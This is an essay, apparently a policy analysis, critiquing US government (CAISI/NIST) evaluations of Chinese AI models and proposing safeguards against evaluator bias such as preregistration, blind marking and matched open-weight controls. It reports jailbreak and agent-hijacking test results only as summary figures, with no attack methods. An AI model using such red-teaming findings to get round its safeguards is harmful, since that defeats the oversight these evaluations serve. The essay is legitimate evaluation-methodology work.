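Hartford wrote the most detailed attack on the 2025 report, calling it a "hit piece" and objecting that it contains no evidence of backdoors or spying. That is true, but CAISI's announcement didn't claim to have found any.

Hartford's accusation that NIST blurred the difference between DeepSeek's app and its downloadable weights is better supported. CAISI tested only the weights, but in its announcement it reported a nearly 1,000% rise in downloads and warned of national security risks without explaining which ones apply to someone who runs the model offline. CAISI handled this better in its GLM-5.2 report, where it warned that its results might not apply to hosted versions.

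#### Risks common to open-weight models

Hartford also argues that CAISI presented a weakness of open-weight models as a weakness of Chinese ones, and asks why it left out Llama and Mistral. CAISI did include one American open-weight model, gpt-oss, among its four reference models. We can use CAISI's figures to roughly test Hartford's claim that gpt-oss is very easy to jailbreak.

CAISI measured jailbreak rates of 94% for R1-0528 and 8% for the American reference models. If the 8% is a simple average of all four reference models, their rates add up to 32%, so the rate for gpt-oss, which also has open weights, could be no higher than that. In that case, open weights alone don't explain DeepSeek's result. But CAISI's announcement doesn't make clear which models the average covers, and the calculation fails if it left out gpt-oss. CAISI could have settled the question by publishing a rate for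 each model.

Hartford's suggestion to test older American models is also useful. CAISI measures how many months Chinese models lag in capability, and it could do the same for security. If R1-0528 resisted jailbreaks about as well as an American model from 2023, that would suggest its developer is a young company that hasn't yet done much safety training. A buyer choosing between current models would still want them compared with each other.

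#### Private tests

Hartford calls CAISI's private benchmarks "advocacy research" because nobody else can reproduce the results. Keeping the benchmarks private guards against contamination, but it also prevents outsiders who suspect a mistake from checking.

The objection has limited force against CAISI's capability results, because V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive, a public test that a sceptic could run. The objection has more force against the security results. In the GLM-5.2 report, the hijacking benchmark and both sets of harmful requests are private, and only the count of refusals during ExploitBench tasks uses a public benchmark. CAISI has also promised a detailed description of PortBench, but its July report described the test in only two sentences.

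Publishing a benchmark doesn't guarantee that others can repeat the results either. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, cites a review of 24 benchmarks, 17 of which had no easy-to-run scripts for reproducing the original results.

#### CAISI's replies

CAISI's best answer to the charge of selective testing is its statement in the V4 Pro report that it "pre-committed to its overall benchmark suite". But the report doesn't link to a plan or give the date of the commitment, so readers have to trust CAISI on this. CAISI also doesn't say that it fixed the reference models in advance, or the rule that left GPT-5.4 mini as the only American model in the cost comparison.

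CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese companies. It found that V4 Pro was cheaper than its American rival on most benchmarks and that public hijacking attacks never worked on GLM-5.2. Publishing these results shows that CAISI doesn't suppress every inconvenient finding. It is weaker evidence against subtle bias, because an evaluator can make slightly unfair choices about what to test and then report the results honestly.

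Readers also can't tell what CAISI has left unpublished. As NIST quotes it, the AI Action Plan calls for CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate", which gives it discretion. CAISI's last published political test of a Chinese model was in December 2025. It may have stopped running these tests or only stopped publishing them.

The joint test of Kimi K3 provides some outside scrutiny, since British staff would probably have noticed a serious fault. But that scrutiny is less independent because Britain is a US ally and NIST lists UK AISI among CAISI's partners. UK AISI's separate work is a more useful check on how CAISI presents its results, because it describes the gap as one between open and closed models rather than between countries.

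### Three places where bias can enter

| Stage | How bias could arise | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tests | The evaluator drops a benchmark on which the foreign model did well | A registered plan, open-weight controls, a neutral custodian for private questions |
| Running them | The evaluator finds and fixes faults only for models it knows well | Equal effort with a log, blind marking, released records |
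| Wording the result | The evaluator calls one country's model "far behind" and another's "competitive" for the same gap | A headline drafted in advance, a right of reply |

Someone who expects the American model to win will naturally look for a fault in the test when it loses and accept the result when it wins, even if they are acting in good faith.

NIST has begun to write standards for this work. In January 2026 it published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests, and asked for comments by 31 March. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes the draft. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which the American and British institutes belong, published more specific advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

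The July guidance mostly covers tests of what a model can do. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave, and it refers readers elsewhere for the problems of testing agents. CAISI's most disputed findings, on hijacking, jailbreaks and political narratives, therefore fall largely outside the guidance.

### Registering the plan

Publishing only selected results can make one model look worse than another when they are equally good. Suppose an evaluator runs two equally good models on 20 benchmarks, and chance makes the difference between their scores on each benchmark vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the evaluator publishes only the foreign model's five worst results relative to the other model, the foreign model will seem to trail by about 5 points on average.

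Carro and colleagues describe how drug companies buried evidence that their products were ineffective or had side effects, and how most jurisdictions now require researchers to register a clinical trial's methods in advance. They propose the same step for AI tests, mainly because developers have an incentive to make their models look good. A government testing a rival's model has an incentive to make it look bad, and registration makes it harder to act on either incentive.

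The International Network calls preregistration best practice. Evaluators should write, review and approve both the experiments and a draft of the report before they set up the model. Drafting the report early helps keep the wording impartial, as well as the choice of tests. CAISI could have approved the sentence "V4 Pro lags the frontier by about __ months" before it knew the number, along with a rule for when to describe a gap as large. The GLM-5.2 report, which CAISI completed in the same month as the guidance, mentions no registered plan.

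Researchers have already shown what such a plan should contain. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that evaluators publicly register their hypotheses, methods and decision rules, and record the scores they expect. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic studies represent AI capabilities, has a time-stamped protocol on a public registry and lists its later departures from that protocol. Departures are acceptable if the evaluator explains them. CAISI could have used such a list to explain why it dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench between May and July 2026.

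The evaluator can publish its test plan while keeping the questions private. Before the test, it can add a long random string to the question file, run the file through a hash function to produce a short code, and publish the code. Changing a single character in the file would change the code, so an auditor who later sees the file can recalculate the code to confirm that nobody has altered the questions. The evaluator must also keep a public list of every plan it registers. Otherwise it could register several and reveal only the one that worked out best.

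Registration would take little time, because CAISI reuses most of its benchmarks. CAISI could register one standing plan for all new models and add a short note of any changes. The plan would show developers which public tests to prepare for, but CAISI's earlier reports already do that.

### Giving every model the same effort

Bias can enter during the runs if the evaluator fixes a fault in the testing software for one model but not another. Suppose an American and a Chinese model would each solve 50% of the tasks, but a fault spoils one run in ten for both, so each scores 45%. If the evaluator finds the American score suspiciously low and fixes the fault for that model only, the American model's score rises to 50% while the Chinese model's stays at 45%.

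A small example from the V4 Pro report shows why evaluators need a rule for handling failed runs. CAISI had technical problems when it ran GPT-5.4 mini on ARC-AGI-2, so it left that model's score blank. That was the right decision, since a failed run isn't evidence of weak ability. But readers can't tell whether CAISI would have noticed the same problem in a Chinese model's run or recorded a low score instead.

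The evaluator should therefore spend the same number of hours on each model's prompts and settings, read the same number of failed runs, and keep a log of both. The International Network already recommends that evaluators record every change, including settings they later abandoned, along with the reason for it and its effect. The evaluator should also log any help from developers, because an American company's engineers may have solved problems that CAISI's staff had to solve alone for GLM-5.2.

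Evaluators can put equal effort into testing each model while using different prompts. The Network advises that marking should be the same for every model, but that the way a model produces its answers may differ if the aim is to see its best performance. CAISI used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests, which fits that advice. Its report doesn't make clear whether it also looked for the best prompt for each of the other models.

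Evaluators also need to tune prompts on different questions from those used for the final score. The Network suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. For a 30-problem contest like OTIS-AIME, that would leave only six to nine questions for the final test. CAISI would do better to tune its prompts on an older contest and use the whole of the new one for the score.

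Feedback to American companies may create another inequality. According to NIST's presentation, CAISI's agreements with frontier laboratories include confidential sharing of results to improve safeguards. A company could use those results to train its next model against the kinds of attack that CAISI uses. Users would benefit if the model then resisted other attacks too, but part of its lead over a Chinese model might come from this feedback. CAISI should state which companies have received feedback from earlier rounds of each test.

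#### Hiding the model's name

The evaluator should remove model and company names before marking answers, just as the people who judge a patient's progress in a drug trial often don't know which treatment the patient received. Blind marking matters when a person or another AI model judges whether an answer is harmful or biased, but it makes little difference when a program checks whether software works. Even without names, a grader might still recognise a model's style.

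The same people often decide whether a strange run was a fault, a refusal or cheating. They should make those decisions blind too, because each one can remove a failure from a model's record. This would take some staff time but would not compromise secrecy.

### Choosing the controls

To separate the effect of open weights from the effect of Chinese development, an evaluator needs open-weight models from its own country and its allies as controls. Cisco tested models from Alibaba and DeepSeek alongside ones from Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. But the Google model was a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma, hundreds of times smaller than DeepSeek's. Controls should match the Chinese models as closely as possible in size and release date, or a difference in results may have nothing to do with where the models were developed.

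The controls could include Amazon's Ergo, Reflection AI's Beam and Mistral's largest open model. If they proved as easy to jailbreak as the Chinese models, the evaluator should describe the risk as a risk of open-weight models. Testing the controls would mainly require computing time and would not compromise secrecy. The results might embarrass a domestic company, which is a good reason to name the controls in the registered plan.

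### Letting outsiders check

#### The developer's reply

American companies can already discuss CAISI's findings with it in private, but none of CAISI's reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 or the first DeepSeek models includes a reply from the Chinese developer. The GLM-5.2 report partly makes up for this by giving, in each section, what Z.ai had said about its own results, or noting that it had published none. But Z.ai wrote those statements before the test, so it couldn't have used them to point out an error in it.

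Before publishing, the evaluator should send the developer the settings, scores and draft conclusions, allow five working days for a reply, and publish any reply unedited. It could withhold details of successful attacks. If the developer doesn't reply, the evaluator should publish anyway. A reply from Z.ai could have cleared up simple questions, such as whether it serves the compressed FP8 version that CAISI tested.

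This needn't have delayed the GLM-5.2 report, which NIST published nine days after the date on its cover. It would have been harder with Kimi K3, because the evaluators published only a week after the model's launch. In urgent cases, the evaluator could publish first and add the reply later.

#### Scores for each task, and transcripts

The easiest way to open a private benchmark to scrutiny is to publish a table showing which numbered tasks each model passed, without revealing the questions. Anyone could then recalculate the lag without PortBench, or with different weights for each subject. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that NIST's draft already suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for individual items.

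Such a table would also show how consistent a model is if the evaluator ran each task several times. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with five runs per task. They point out that two models can have the same average even if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably. The consistent model is easier to use safely because its users can learn which tasks to avoid.

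Transcripts, the full records of what a model read, wrote and did, show more than final scores. In a simulated customer-service test, the Princeton researchers found from transcripts that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, which the final scores did not show. In its draft, NIST calls releasing transcripts an emerging practice. Outsiders could check them for software faults, unfair scoring and cheating.

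Publishing transcripts, however, would reveal the questions in a private benchmark. The transcripts could also end up in later models' training data, and some might contain working attacks. CAISI could release transcripts from public mathematics, science and software tests with little risk. For private or dangerous material, it could let a few outside reviewers read a random sample in a secure room. If the developer chose one of the reviewers, the review would be more convincing to the other side.

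### A neutral home for private questions

A custodian holds private questions, runs models on them and returns the scores. NIST has designed such a programme for other purposes. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, anyone who accepts the rules can submit a model for testing on hidden data, and NIST will publish the results. Testing was due to begin in summer 2026 with quantum dots, genomics and events in videos. NIST also states that its results are not endorsements of any product, whereas Lutnick's remarks on DeepSeek lacked that neutrality.

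AITE shows that using a custodian is practical, but NIST could hardly be neutral in a contest between the United States and China. A better precedent is ARC-AGI-2, whose semi-private puzzles belong to the ARC Prize Foundation rather than a government. CAISI has already used them to test V4 Pro.

Tests that both governments would accept should have a custodian in a third country. Singapore would be a plausible choice, since it belongs to the International Network and has brought Chinese and Western scientists together on AI safety. Each side could contribute half the questions, and the custodian would run every model on all of them and publish scores for each half. If Chinese models did well only on the Chinese half and American models only on the American half, that would suggest bias in how each side wrote its questions.

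Both governments would lose some control, and a leak would spoil the test for everyone. The custodian would also need enough computing power to run the largest open-weight models. Closed-weight models would be harder to test, because the questions would have to go to the developer's servers unless the developer let the custodian host the model. Neither government would hand over tests that draw on classified knowledge, so this arrangement suits mathematics, software and political questions better than biological weapons.

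### Rewriting a headline finding

Reporting standards help only if they change what people read. NIST's draft advises evaluators to state their uncertainty and to claim no more than a benchmark measures (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a similar standard for how developers' own reports describe biological and chemical tests. But Carro and colleagues warn that a form completed after the test can make bad practice look respectable.

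CAISI's headline on V4 Pro was that its capabilities "lag behind the frontier by about 8 months". Using only figures that CAISI published, a fuller version would read:

> In April 2026, we ran the published weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro on our own servers, with maximum reasoning and the developer's recommended settings. We used the same agent scaffold and token budgets for every model. Across nine benchmarks in five equally weighted subjects, V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 points, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 ± 27 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28 (95% confidence intervals). V4 Pro's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about eight months earlier. V4 Pro roughly matched Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but trailed it in software engineering, hacking and abstract reasoning. We estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. The confidence intervals don't include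 uncertainty about our choice of benchmarks. Outsiders can't freely rerun two of the nine benchmarks.

The new version names the models and explains how CAISI ran them. It also replaces "the frontier", which here means the best American models, with a comparison that readers can check. If there is room for only one sentence, CAISI could write: "On our tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, an American model released eight months earlier."

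Points on an ability scale mean little to most readers, so the report should also convert them into success rates. V4 Pro scores 199 points below Opus 4.6, with a margin of error of about 39 points if the errors in the two scores are independent. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76% of the time, with a plausible range of 72–80%.

The biggest uncertainty comes from the choice of benchmarks. CAISI could estimate it by recalculating the lag nine times, leaving out a different benchmark each time. If the results ranged from five to ten months, the headline should give that range. NIST has also published a method, NIST AI 800-3, that often measures the uncertainty of benchmark scores more precisely than current techniques, and has demonstrated it on 22 models and three benchmarks.

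Before publishing, the evaluator should also check whether it would use the same words if the countries were reversed. Hartford asks readers to imagine a Chinese government report that treated Meta's Llama as CAISI treated DeepSeek. A simpler test uses CAISI's own table, where V4 Pro is 460 points behind GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini is 511 points behind. An evaluator that describes V4 Pro as "trailing far behind" should be willing to describe GPT-5.4 mini the same way.
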